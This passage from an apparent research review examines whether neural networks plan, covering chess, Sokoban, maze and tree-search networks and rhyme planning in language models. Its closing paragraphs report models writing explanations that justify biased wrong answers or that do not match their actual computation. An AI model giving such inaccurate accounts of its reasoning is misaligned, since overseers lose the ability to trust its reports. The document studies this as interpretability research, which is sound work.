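These tests show that the network represents the line, but the line might not be why the correct move ranked first. The researchers therefore took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at layer 13, and cut the same weight. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other weights. Also cutting the matching weight in L13H3, a second head that Cruz had identified, raised the figure to 44.4%. They regard these rates as lower bounds, since the information can also travel by other paths. Still, in more than half of these puzzles, nobody has shown that the correct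 move depended on look-ahead.

The network often loses the correct move very late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the move still ranks first after the last attention sublayer. Only the last feed-forward network follows, so it must be what displaces the move in those puzzles.

Across the solved and forgotten puzzles combined, the last layer helps more often than it hurts. Looking only at forgotten puzzles hides this, because their definition excludes every puzzle that the last layer corrects. The correct move ranks first at layer 13 in 76.7% of solved puzzles, and the last layer corrects the rest, about 5,500. In 3,781 forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranks first at layer 13 but the last layer replaces it with a wrong one.

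### Steering away from safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves, which is usually sensible but wrong in positions that call for a sacrifice. To measure this, they used scoring rules from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine with separate formulas for features such as king safety and threats. If $c(s)$ is the score of position $s$ on one feature, $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of that move at layer $\ell$, the layer's preference for the feature is

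$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

This is the average change in the feature if one picks moves according to that layer. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, earlier layers tended to favour attacking moves, while the last layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The researchers then computed the direction in activation space that most increases the full network's preference for a feature, averaged over many positions. They added or subtracted this vector on all 64 squares. The best setting reduced the emphasis on the opponent's threats at layer 13, using a vector half as long as a typical activation. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and the researchers had not used any of these puzzles to choose the setting.

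On a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, the same edit led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had failed before and to fail 129 of those it had solved before, or about 1.5%. This raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. To avoid fitting the edit's strength to one sample, the researchers also repeatedly chose the strength on half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half, which gave a solve rate of 92.4%. Fifty random directions tested in the same way did much worse.

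They also checked whether the vector simply encourages captures, checks and sacrifices. Features that distinguish these moves from others did tend to work better for steering. But three of the four safety features, including the opponent's threats, worked better than that relationship predicted. The fourth, the player's own king safety, worked only slightly better than predicted.

### Does steering show why the move was lost?

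The researchers conclude that learned preferences for safety are a primary cause of forgotten puzzles. The steering results support a weaker claim, because the researchers built the vector to change which kinds of move the network outputs, and these puzzles reward risky moves. Steering towards risk could therefore fix many failures even if something else had caused them, such as an error in how the last layer evaluated the winning line.

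Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that the network never solved at any layer, which makes this concern more serious. If steering worked only by protecting a solution the network had already found, it should not have solved any of these. Together with the 62.4% recovery rate for forgotten puzzles in the same general set, this implies that about 240 of the 519 gains came from puzzles where the correct move had never ranked first.

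The 71.7% recovery rate also needs to be compared with the effect of random directions on the same forgotten puzzles. The unedited network solves none of these puzzles, by definition, so a disturbance can only raise the score, and some puzzles need only a tiny change. The researchers tested random directions on the general set, where a disturbance can also lower the score. Testing them on the forgotten set would show how much of the recovery depends on the content of the vector.

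Steering the network at layer 2 towards attacks on the opponent's king provides better evidence that something in the last layer overrides the correct move. This recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. The correct move's odds hardly changed through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain appeared in the last layer. The early edit evidently weakened the last layer's override rather than helping the network find the correct move.

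To establish the cause, researchers would have to find the part of the last feed-forward network that lowers the correct move's score, show that it responds to danger, and remove that part. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how the network implements the preference for safety. Testing the edited network in positions where a tempting sacrifice fails would also help.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this kind of test with a case study of BT4, the newer Leela network. The researchers replaced the network's sublayers with approximations made of separate, more interpretable features. In one position, White can give checkmate immediately, but BT4 assigns that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Removing the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 raised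 the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%. Taking the pawn itself off the board had about the same effect.

Lin and colleagues attribute the hesitation to the network overvaluing defense. The pawn feature clearly matters, but changing the later steps in their explanation had small effects. For example, making the network register a rook threat on g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture only from 35.8% to 32.6%. They describe the capture as the more conservative choice, although it also gives check. The example covers only one position and doesn't show that an earlier layer had already chosen the checkmate.

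### What training asked for and what search repairs

Another possible explanation for the forgotten puzzles is that the search Leela's policy head learned to imitate had missed the sacrifices, in which case rejecting them would match its training. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with the original training settings on each puzzle. In forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the search's visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of cases. The layer-13 policy was closer to the search's distribution of visits than the final output was in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles.

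The training objective would therefore have favoured the correct move, but these exact positions probably never occurred in training. The network could have carried over a preference that works well in ordinary positions. This possibility is consistent with the safety explanation but does not confirm it.

The full engine usually recovers. Its search chooses which move to explore by adding a bonus to each move's current value estimate $Q$:

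$$Q(s,m) + k\,P(s,m)\,\frac{\sqrt{\text{total visits}}}{1 + \text{visits to } m}$$

Here $P$ is the network's probability for the move and $k$ sets the size of the bonus. A low probability delays the first visit to a sacrifice. Once the search tries the sacrifice, the value head usually evaluates the resulting position favourably, and the search returns to the move. The table shows how often the engine plays the correct first move in forgotten puzzles when its policy comes from the final layer or from layer 13. A node is a position in the search tree, and with one node the engine plays the policy's top move.

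| Search limit (nodes) | Final-layer policy | Layer-13 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

In solved puzzles, the final-layer policy does better, but its advantage shrinks quickly with search. With eight nodes, the layer-13 policy already finds 98.6% of the correct moves. Explaining the network's preferred move therefore does not by itself explain the engine's move, because even a short search often leads the engine to play a different one.

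### From one position to a whole game

A line of play that Leela represents can fail to determine its current move, and is even less certain to determine later ones. Leela computes each move afresh, though its input includes the game's recent positions. After Leela sacrifices a knight, its last layer could therefore reject the rook move that justified the sacrifice.

In puzzles, the network often follows the right first move with the right later moves. It solves 88.6% of the 10,000 general puzzles, which means that it plays all of its moves in the line or finds a different immediate checkmate. But these lines are short, and the puzzle supplies the opponent's replies. The score also doesn't show whether the network foresaw the later moves at the start or found each one only when it had to play it.

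A limited search, mainly of papers from June 2025 onwards, found no study that tracks a chess network's internal lines of play across successive moves. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) comes closest, plotting whole games as paths through a network's representation space. Decisive games tend to follow smooth paths towards regions associated with a win or a loss, while close games fluctuate around the centre. But the network processes each position independently, and the paths show how the game is going but not which moves the network expects.

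The existing probes could supply the missing test. At each of the network's turns $t$ in ordinary games, researchers could decode the follow-up move $\hat m_t$ that it represents, then measure

$$\Pr\big(a_{t+1} = \hat m_t \mid \text{the opponent replies as predicted}\big)$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is the move it plays on its next turn. The sample would have to include positions where the network isn't confident about its later moves, because the puzzle filters remove most cases in which it could change its mind. When the network abandons a line, the layer-by-layer readings could show whether the follow-up never ranked first on the new board or ranked first and then lost its place in the last layers.

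## What let a one-step explanation cover an episode

Only the Sokoban network has an explanation that connects one step to most of an episode, and even that explanation can't predict which box the agent will push next. The table compares the Sokoban network with the other two. The chess column describes experiments in which the network was given only the current position.

| | Sokoban network | Maze network | Chess network |
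|---|---|---|---|
| What carries information between steps | Hidden state and board | The mouse's position, since the maze stays fixed | The board |
| Where the relevant representation lies | Path channels in all three layers | Cheese-tracking channels about halfway through, direction channels near the end | The squares of future moves, mostly in the middle and later layers |
| What the account describes | Weights and activations | Activations | Activations, including attention patterns |
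| Strongest whole-episode test passed | Repeated edits made the agent solve whole levels by the long route | Silencing one direction channel raised the share of mazes where the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52% | None over a game, but steering raised the share of short puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.5% |
| Known failures | Order of boxes unexplained, plans fade on long routes | Route-finding unexplained, weak control far from the usual path | Weaker evidence outside sacrifices, last layers can override a correct line |

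An explanation based on a network's activations applies to the boards that researchers tested. One based on its weights also covers boards that the agent reaches later, because the kernels are the same on every board, though their effects still depend on the activations they receive. Taufeeque and colleagues draw this contrast between their analysis and explanations of language models that hold only for a single prompt.

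### How the three accounts do on the four tests

All three explanations help predict the network's next action. In Sokoban, the next-action channels predict it almost perfectly. In the maze, a direction channel reliably predicted moves to the right. The chess explanation is the least predictive of the three, because the network can represent a winning line and still play another move.

The rest of an episode is easiest to predict in the maze, because knowing the mouse's destination is enough to predict most of its path. Simple distances predict fairly well whether the mouse will reach the cheese, although they don't describe the network's computation. In Sokoban, the box probe predicts most pushes 50 steps ahead but not their order. The chess probe usually predicts the third move of the line, but researchers tested it only on puzzles with a predictable continuation.

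Researchers have redirected whole episodes in Sokoban and in the maze by repeating edits at every step. In chess, the look-ahead experiments measured effects on only one move. The steering result in the table covers several moves, but that edit changed a general preference for safe play rather than a particular line of play.

Only the Sokoban account includes rules for how the representation changes after each action. The maze and chess networks keep nothing between steps, so the test for them is whether they arrive at the same goal or line again on the next board. The maze network's arrow maps show its answer at every square but not the reason for it, and the chess network has not yet been tested this way.

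One success in three cases is weak evidence about causes, especially as the networks differ in many ways. Comparing variants of the Sokoban network is more informative because they differ in fewer ways. In the table below, DRC(1,9) has one layer that runs nine times per step, and DRC(9,1) has nine layers that each run once per step.

| Variant | Can probes read a plan? | Does the plan improve over extra steps? | Do edits change behaviour? |
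|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | Yes, but less well for distant moves (F1 72.3%) | Yes | Not tested |
| DRC(1,9) | Yes | Yes | Yes, more reliably for agent routes than for box routes |
| DRC(9,1) | Only in layers 6 to 9 | Yes | Yes, in some layers |
| Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet | Yes (F1 84.5%) | No, it has no memory | Not tested |
| Bush and colleagues' ResNet | Yes, best in the middle layers | Not applicable, it has no memory | Yes, best in the first layer |
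| DRC(3,3) trained on Mini PacMan | Partly, for the next 16 steps | It appears to | Not tested |

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that their finding of a causally represented plan also holds for DRC(1,1) and their ResNet, but for these two networks they report only probes, not edits. Bush and colleagues made edits in a ResNet of their own, which supports the claim for ResNets but leaves it untested by edits in DRC(1,1).

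### Simple rules and few moves

Some features of these environments made the behaviour itself simpler. In Sokoban, what happens to a square depends only on the squares around it, so a small kernel can encode the result of a push. Because the rules involve no chance, a correct plan stays correct until the agent has carried it out. There are only four directions, so four sets of maps can represent any route.

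Chess also has exact rules, but a rook can cross the whole board in one move, and an opponent makes half of the moves. A chess move needs a starting square and a target square, which gives 64 × 63 = 4,032 ordered pairs, including impossible moves. That makes a map for every possible move impractical, but it doesn't completely prevent explanation, because the chess network scores each move from just two squares.

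Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3), the same architecture as their Sokoban network, on Mini PacMan for the same 250 million steps. The agent moves through a 13 × 13 maze, eating food and avoiding ghosts that chase it. After it eats a power pill, the ghosts flee, and the agent can eat them for 20 turns.

The probe that predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter a square in Sokoban worked poorly here. Bush and colleagues had more success predicting only the next 16 steps. Probes that read a single square could predict whether the agent would visit it in that time. They needed the surrounding squares to also predict the direction, so the network may spread that information over several squares or not represent it at all. In the decoded examples, the plans often led to a nearby pill or an edible ghost, and the network often changed large parts of them.

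This suggests that the long, stable plans in Sokoban depend a good deal on the game. But Mini PacMan is an imperfect comparison, because the food reappears in the same maze whenever the agent has eaten it all. The agent may therefore cross a square many times, and a record of its next visit may be of little use. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary and think they may have probed for the wrong concepts.

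None of the variants tests whether full observation matters, because every agent sees its whole board. There is reason to think it does, because an agent with a partial view has to remember both what it has seen and what it intends to do, and erasing its hidden state would remove both. In Sokoban, the loss from erasing the path channels is easier to interpret because the boxes are always in view.

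### The layout of the board

In all these game-playing networks, the activations preserve the board's layout, though the maze network does so at a coarser scale. This mainly made the networks easier to study, because researchers knew where to look for information about each square. Bush and colleagues expect the same approach to work for convolutional networks that play Atari games, but probably not for networks that control simulated robots and have no spatial structure, where researchers would have to probe a whole layer at once.

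The layout may also help a network learn to plan, since idle steps helped the DRC networks but not an LSTM without a grid-shaped memory. But it is not sufficient for an episode-level explanation, since the maze and chess networks have it too.

It isn't necessary for a detailed explanation either. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) examines a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters that finds paths in trees. Each tree is a set of 16 nodes that branch out from a root. The input lists the connections in random order, followed by a goal and the root, and the network writes the path from the root to the goal one node at a time. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had not seen in training.

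The first layer attaches to each node the name of the node above it. The next layers then start from the goal, and each climbs one level of the tree. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of an attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If their account is right, the swap should do no harm. They measured the result with the prediction error $L$, which is higher for worse predictions:

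$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{swapped}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

A value of 1 means the swap did not hurt performance, and 0 means the network did no better than guessing. For paths of up to five connections, the value was close to 1. On longer paths, the heads in the last two layers worked differently, and swapping their outputs made the network confidently wrong. The network handles longer paths partly by building other pieces of the route in parallel and joining them. If that isn't enough, it uses a rule of thumb about which of the next nodes are dead ends.

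This limit affects only the early choices on a long path, because the network runs again after writing each node, and each time the path ahead is shorter. On a path of seven connections, the simple account covers the last five choices but not the first two. Testing the account on randomly chosen steps could make it look better than it is, because one wrong choice at the start makes the whole path wrong.

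*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses a one-layer transformer on a similar task. The network can't climb the tree layer by layer, but each node it outputs becomes part of its next input, so the written path carries its progress from one step to the next, much as the hidden state does in Sokoban. To produce a path from root to goal, the network first finds the path from goal to root and then reverses it.

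### Repeated computation and memory

Every network in the comparison keeps the same weights throughout an episode. This is necessary for composition, because an explanation of one step would not carry over to the next if the weights changed in between. The Sokoban network, the DRC, differs from the others because it also reuses its weights within a step, and each pass leaves the plan in a form the next pass can extend.

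A ResNet has different weights in each layer, so a rule that holds in one layer may not hold in the next. Its plan is also harder to locate. In Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet, probes on a single layer reached an F1 of at most 63.9%, compared with 84.5% for a probe on all layers combined. In Bush and colleagues' ResNet, edits worked best in the first layer, although probes were more accurate in later layers. Similarly, in DRC(9,1), box edits were much more successful in layer 6 than in layer 8, although probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8.

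Memory that carries a plan from step to step is useful but not essential for reading the plan at one step. Probes read the plans of the ResNet and DRC(3,3) about equally well, although the ResNet solved 59.4% of medium levels and DRC(3,3) solved 76.6%. Memory matters more for explaining the whole episode, because it lets researchers follow one plan as it changes. For the ResNet, they would have to explain why separate computations on successive boards keep producing compatible plans.

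Repeating the same computation doesn't guarantee that a network has learned a general method, however. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested two networks that earlier researchers had trained on 9 × 9 mazes. These networks output a picture of the complete path and don't move through the maze. The maze $d$ stays fixed while the hidden state $u$ changes at each repetition:

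$$u_j = T(u_{j-1}, d)$$

With 3,000 repetitions, one of these networks, DT-Net, solved all 100 test mazes at each size tested, up to 99 × 99. It behaved much like dead-end filling, an algorithm that closes off dead ends until only the route remains. The algorithm fails when a maze contains loops, and so did DT-Net. Their outputs agreed on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes of various sizes, some with loops.

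In DT-Net's training mazes, the starting square always had exactly one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more, DT-Net solved only 72% of the 9 × 9 mazes, although dead-end filling would still have worked. The 98.8% agreement didn't carry over to these mazes, even though they look no harder. Adding even a small share of mazes with loops to the training greatly improved performance on such mazes, but more varied training didn't help the networks extrapolate to harder mazes.

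In some mazes, DT-Net alternated between two hidden states indefinitely while the decoded path stayed correct. A plan can therefore persist while activations change, as long as the part the network reads out stays the same.

### Correcting mistakes

The Sokoban network replans after each move, so a rough explanation of it can be more useful than its single-move accuracy suggests, as the 135-parameter readout showed. Mistakes are even easier to recover from in the maze, because the mouse can undo any step by walking back.

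But frequent replanning also makes it harder to predict, from a plan read at the start, exactly what the agent will do at step 30. Bush and colleagues' Mini PacMan examples illustrate this problem. In Sokoban, the network revises its plan less often once routes have formed, and pushes that can't be undone limit how much replanning can repair. This combination was convenient for researchers, because the agent corrected many of its small errors while its long-term box plan stayed fairly stable.

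### Were these agents too easy to explain?

Researchers chose these agents partly because they expected to be able to understand them. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues recommended the DRC for its "ideal balance of complexity and tractability". Bush and colleagues acknowledge that the DRC's grid-shaped memory is particularly well suited to planning in environments like Sokoban. In chess, researchers tested only puzzles that had passed a strict filter. These successes are therefore weak evidence of how often composition would work for agents chosen for other reasons. Even for Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues point out, a different architecture might learn a different algorithm.

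The usual reply is that one example is enough to show that training on rewards alone can produce an agent whose plan people can read, edit and trace to its weights. Nobody designed the path channels, and they appeared in four further training runs, so they weren't the product of one lucky run. These results show that such explanations are possible, but not how common they are, because all five runs used the same architecture and game.

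The selection also makes the failures more informative. Even in a small, fully visible world, researchers can't yet explain how the Sokoban network orders its boxes or how the maze network finds its route. Larger agents in messier environments will probably be harder to explain. Some of these gaps may exist only because few people have worked on these networks, so they don't show that the explanations can't be found.

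Changing one condition at a time would give better evidence than adding more favourable cases. Researchers could train networks on Sokoban boards whose squares are presented in a fixed but scrambled order, so that the game stays the same but neighbouring squares are no longer next to each other in the input. If a network without convolutions still planned well but researchers couldn't find its plan, the layout had mainly helped the researchers. If the network couldn't learn to plan, the layout had helped the agent too. Researchers could test the role of full observation in the same way, by hiding part of the board.

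## Planning found inside language models

Researchers have found plans inside some language models, even though a language model has no board whose squares could hold a plan and chooses each word from tens of thousands of options instead of four moves. Most of these plans cover only a few words of a single response. Much of the debate is about whether the models use the information that probes can read.

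To write a response, a language model first splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer then computes a vector for every token. In each layer, attention heads can bring in information from earlier tokens but never from later ones. From the last token's vector, the model computes the probability of every possible next token:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

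A program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each token in a response is therefore like a step, and the whole response is like an episode. The activations at earlier tokens stay fixed because they can't depend on later tokens, and attention heads can keep reading them. If the model works out a future word at one token, this can influence its output many tokens later.

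### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming poetry is a convenient test of planning because the last word of a line has to rhyme with a word from the line before. A model could improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose the rhyme first and write the line to end on it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated its feed-forward layers with 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt. In one prompt, they asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

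At the word "it", features for the rhyming sound were active. These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", making this edit at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when the edit was at the line break.

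The researchers added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. For example, after a line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which reads naturally but doesn't rhyme. The added feature evidently affected the whole line and could override the rhyme.

This is the same kind of evidence as the Sokoban experiments in which edits sent the agent along a different route. But Bush and colleagues had to renew part of their edit at every step, because the Sokoban network keeps updating its hidden state. In a transformer, the altered activations at the line break stay fixed while the model writes the line, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would repair or replace a poor plan.

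It is also unclear how often the model plans this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their features may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published examples are successes. The 70% result shows that such a feature can control a line when researchers add it, but not how often the model relies on one.

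Each of these explanations applies to a single prompt. The researchers take the model's attention patterns on that prompt as given and add correction terms for what their features don't reproduce. Such an explanation can show that information at the line break promoted "rabbit", but not why the attention heads read from the line break.

Taufeeque and colleagues contrast these single-prompt explanations with their own analysis of the Sokoban network's weights, which applies to all inputs. They acknowledge that Lindsey and colleagues' explanations would together form a larger causal graph than their own. The contrast is fair, though the test on 25 poems shows that one finding extends beyond a single prompt.

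### Information about the future is not yet a plan

An earlier study, *Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024), looked for plans in a task closer to Sokoban. In Blocksworld, a program has to rearrange piles of coloured blocks by picking up and putting down one block at a time. Men and colleagues finetuned two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B. The finetuned models produced fully correct plans for 61% and 63% of the hardest problems, which had six blocks and six steps.

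At the first step, a probe on the Llama model's activations predicted the block involved in the sixth step with 51% accuracy, compared with about 17% for random guessing among six colours. Accuracy improved as the sixth step came closer. The test set had only 80 examples, all from problems the model solved, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Men and colleagues then hid the colours in all the earlier steps of the written plan and revealed them one step at a time. In one case, revealing the second step raised the probability of the correct choice at the sixth by 0.24. They take this as causal evidence that the model isn't greedy, meaning that it considers more than the next action. But the earlier steps also show where the blocks are now, and a greedy model would need that information too.

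Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, found that probes on a model's activations on the prompt could predict properties of the entire response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps and the final answer to a multiple-choice question. They describe this as planning.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, dispute that interpretation. They point out that if a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can probably predict many later tokens, but the task doesn't require a plan. They count a representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model both to write that word later (*forward planning*) and to write an earlier context that suits the word (*backward planning*).

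### Planning one word ahead

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple test of both conditions. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to write "an" before the word that requires it. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

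The larger models had features for "accountant" that were already active at "is". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had been wrong. Multiplying them also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models had some of the mechanism even though they often failed. The edits made little difference when the right answer was "a", which is the usual choice.

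The "accountant" feature might raise the probability of "an" directly. To test this, the researchers froze all the other features and repeated the edits. The effects were much weaker, so the influence must pass partly through other features, including ones that promote "a" or "an". The model could also treat "an accountant" as a single phrase, but it showed similar planning in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where that explanation is less plausible. Together, these tests are convincing evidence that the model plans, though only one word ahead.

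These features appear to represent the planned word in any context, unlike the Sokoban path channels, which specifically mark future moves. To identify a plan, researchers therefore have to find a feature for "accountant" and also show that it is active before the word appears and affects what the model writes in between.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Couplets require planning over a longer distance, and Hanna and Ameisen's results on them were mostly negative. The largest Qwen-3 model they tested rhymed about 60% of the time, but it wrote most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active, and attention heads then retrieved the rhyming sound from the end of the first line.

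When the researchers replaced the features for that sound with those for another, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test whether the rest of the line had adapted, the researchers removed its last word and had the model fill it in while they still steered it towards the new rhyme. The model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the altered line than after the original one. The model was planning the rhyme in advance (forward planning), but this test did not detect it choosing earlier words to lead up to that rhyme (backward planning). However, a few features seemed to prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

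In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. They computed the average difference in activations between first lines ending in one rhyme and first lines ending in another, then added this difference to the activations at the last word of a new first line. In most cases, the models then switched to the other rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

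To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues gave the models each second line they had written, without the first line or the second line's final word, and had them predict the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. They describe implicit planning as a "universal mechanism", present even in the smallest models they tested.

The two tests differ enough for both results to be right. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word, which could hide a small benefit from the words before it. Maar and colleagues could detect a small benefit, but it may come entirely from the last few words. Once a line has reached "in the middle of the", for example, "night" is an easy guess, even if the model chose the rhyme only a moment earlier. Both results fit models that don't prepare for a rhyme until late in the line.

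Adding a vector at the rhyme word has another weakness as evidence of planning. The activations there represent the sound of a word the model has just read, so changing them may resemble changing the prompt. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) therefore distinguishes between the rhyme word and the line break after it. In several models, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, generally better in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at each of these positions with those from a prompt that calls for a different rhyme. The table shows how often the model switched to that rhyme when they did this in all layers.

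| Model | Activations replaced at the rhyme word | Activations replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the rhyme information at the line break. In the others, later tokens relied on the rhyme word itself, even where a probe could read the rhyme from the line break. Size alone can't explain the difference, since one of the others, a Llama model, is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues also found that edits at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B, and in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

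Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. Changing what these heads carried switched the rhyme in 57% of completions, while replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer switched it in 63%. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect. These rates come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 63% figure has a margin of error of about 15 points.

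A model without a plan at the line break could still plan by rereading the rhyme word before each new token and letting it influence the whole line, much as the memoryless ResNet in Sokoban recomputes its plan from each board. Ma and Rui's experiment shows where a model stores the information it uses, but not whether that information affects the words before the rhyme.

### Planning, improvising and keeping alternatives

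Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features that promote "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word. Suppressing them earlier didn't change the words leading up to it. By the researchers' criteria, the model had improvised a rhyme where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned one.

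On short programming problems, the same model planned ahead in some places and improvised in others, sometimes switching between the two from one token to the next. In one problem, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers as 1. A feature promoting "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, eight tokens before the "1". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote the rule.

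Some of the code examples are weaker evidence of planning than they appear. In a problem about computing tetrahedral numbers, the researchers trace the plan to write a "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find", more than 150 tokens earlier. The model can't have computed much by the first layer. Suppressing the feature may have changed the program by disrupting the model's representation of the task.

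Language models seem to plan only a short distance ahead in ordinary prose. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on text from the Pile, a large general collection. The probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. Probes did much better on the rhymes in their couplets, which were also about eight tokens past the line break on average. This suggests that models represent distant words mainly when the task constrains what those words can be. It doesn't rule out plans for a topic or an argument, because the probes predicted only exact tokens.

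*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that the horizon depends on the task, using a measure that doesn't require naming the future token. The researchers compressed groups of activations into a limited set of codes and calculated the mutual information between them. If $A$ is the code for activations before the response and $B$ the code for activations later on, this is

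$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The value is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other. The early activations mainly shared information with the next token in tasks that depend on local grammar, but also with later tokens in tasks that required looking further ahead. They also retained information about correct answers that the model didn't write. This resembles the competing routes in Sokoban, but without interventions, the method can't show whether the model compares these alternatives.

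Plans in language models may be so short partly because of how the models are trained. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning for later words, because it always supplies the correct text so far, whatever the model would have written. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own output, including its mistakes. The Sokoban network learned entirely through reinforcement learning. Hanna and Ameisen also found that planning increased with model size, so results from these fairly small models may underestimate how much larger ones plan.

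### Is longer reasoning like pacing?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This looks similar to pacing, in which the Sokoban agent walks in a circle while its network improves the plan. In both cases, the network runs more times before making an important choice.

Pacing cycles are only partly like reasoning tokens. A pacing cycle changes only the Sokoban network's hidden state and adds no message to its input, whereas a reasoning token becomes part of the input to every later run of the language model. The language model can therefore write an intermediate result and read it later, like anything else in the prompt.

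The message also provides a feedback path that a standard transformer otherwise lacks. The Sokoban network feeds its top layer's output back into its bottom layer, but each layer of a transformer can use only what lower layers computed, even at earlier tokens. The last layer's results can therefore get back to the first layer only through the token the model writes. Qwen3-32B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token can carry at most about 17 bits ($\log_2 151{,}936 \approx 17.2$). A longer result has to be spread over several tokens.

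Extra tokens could therefore help by giving the model more runs and by recording intermediate results. Sokoban's thinking steps provide only the first benefit, because they leave no record on the board. In a language model, researchers could replace the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, which keeps the runs but removes the content. They could also change a number in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

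A model can also write out reasoning for an answer it has already chosen. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote explanations justifying it. They also cite later work that found the same in newer reasoning models. They think such a model must already have chosen the answer when it starts to explain, which would make the explanation a case of backward planning. That is plausible, but whatever biased the model remains in the prompt, so it could instead influence each reasoning step separately, without an early decision.

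Lindsey and colleagues give a clearer example of a model's text not matching its computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, some of its features estimated the sum while others computed the last digit. Asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. But it wrote this explanation after the answer, so the example doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is equally unrelated to it.

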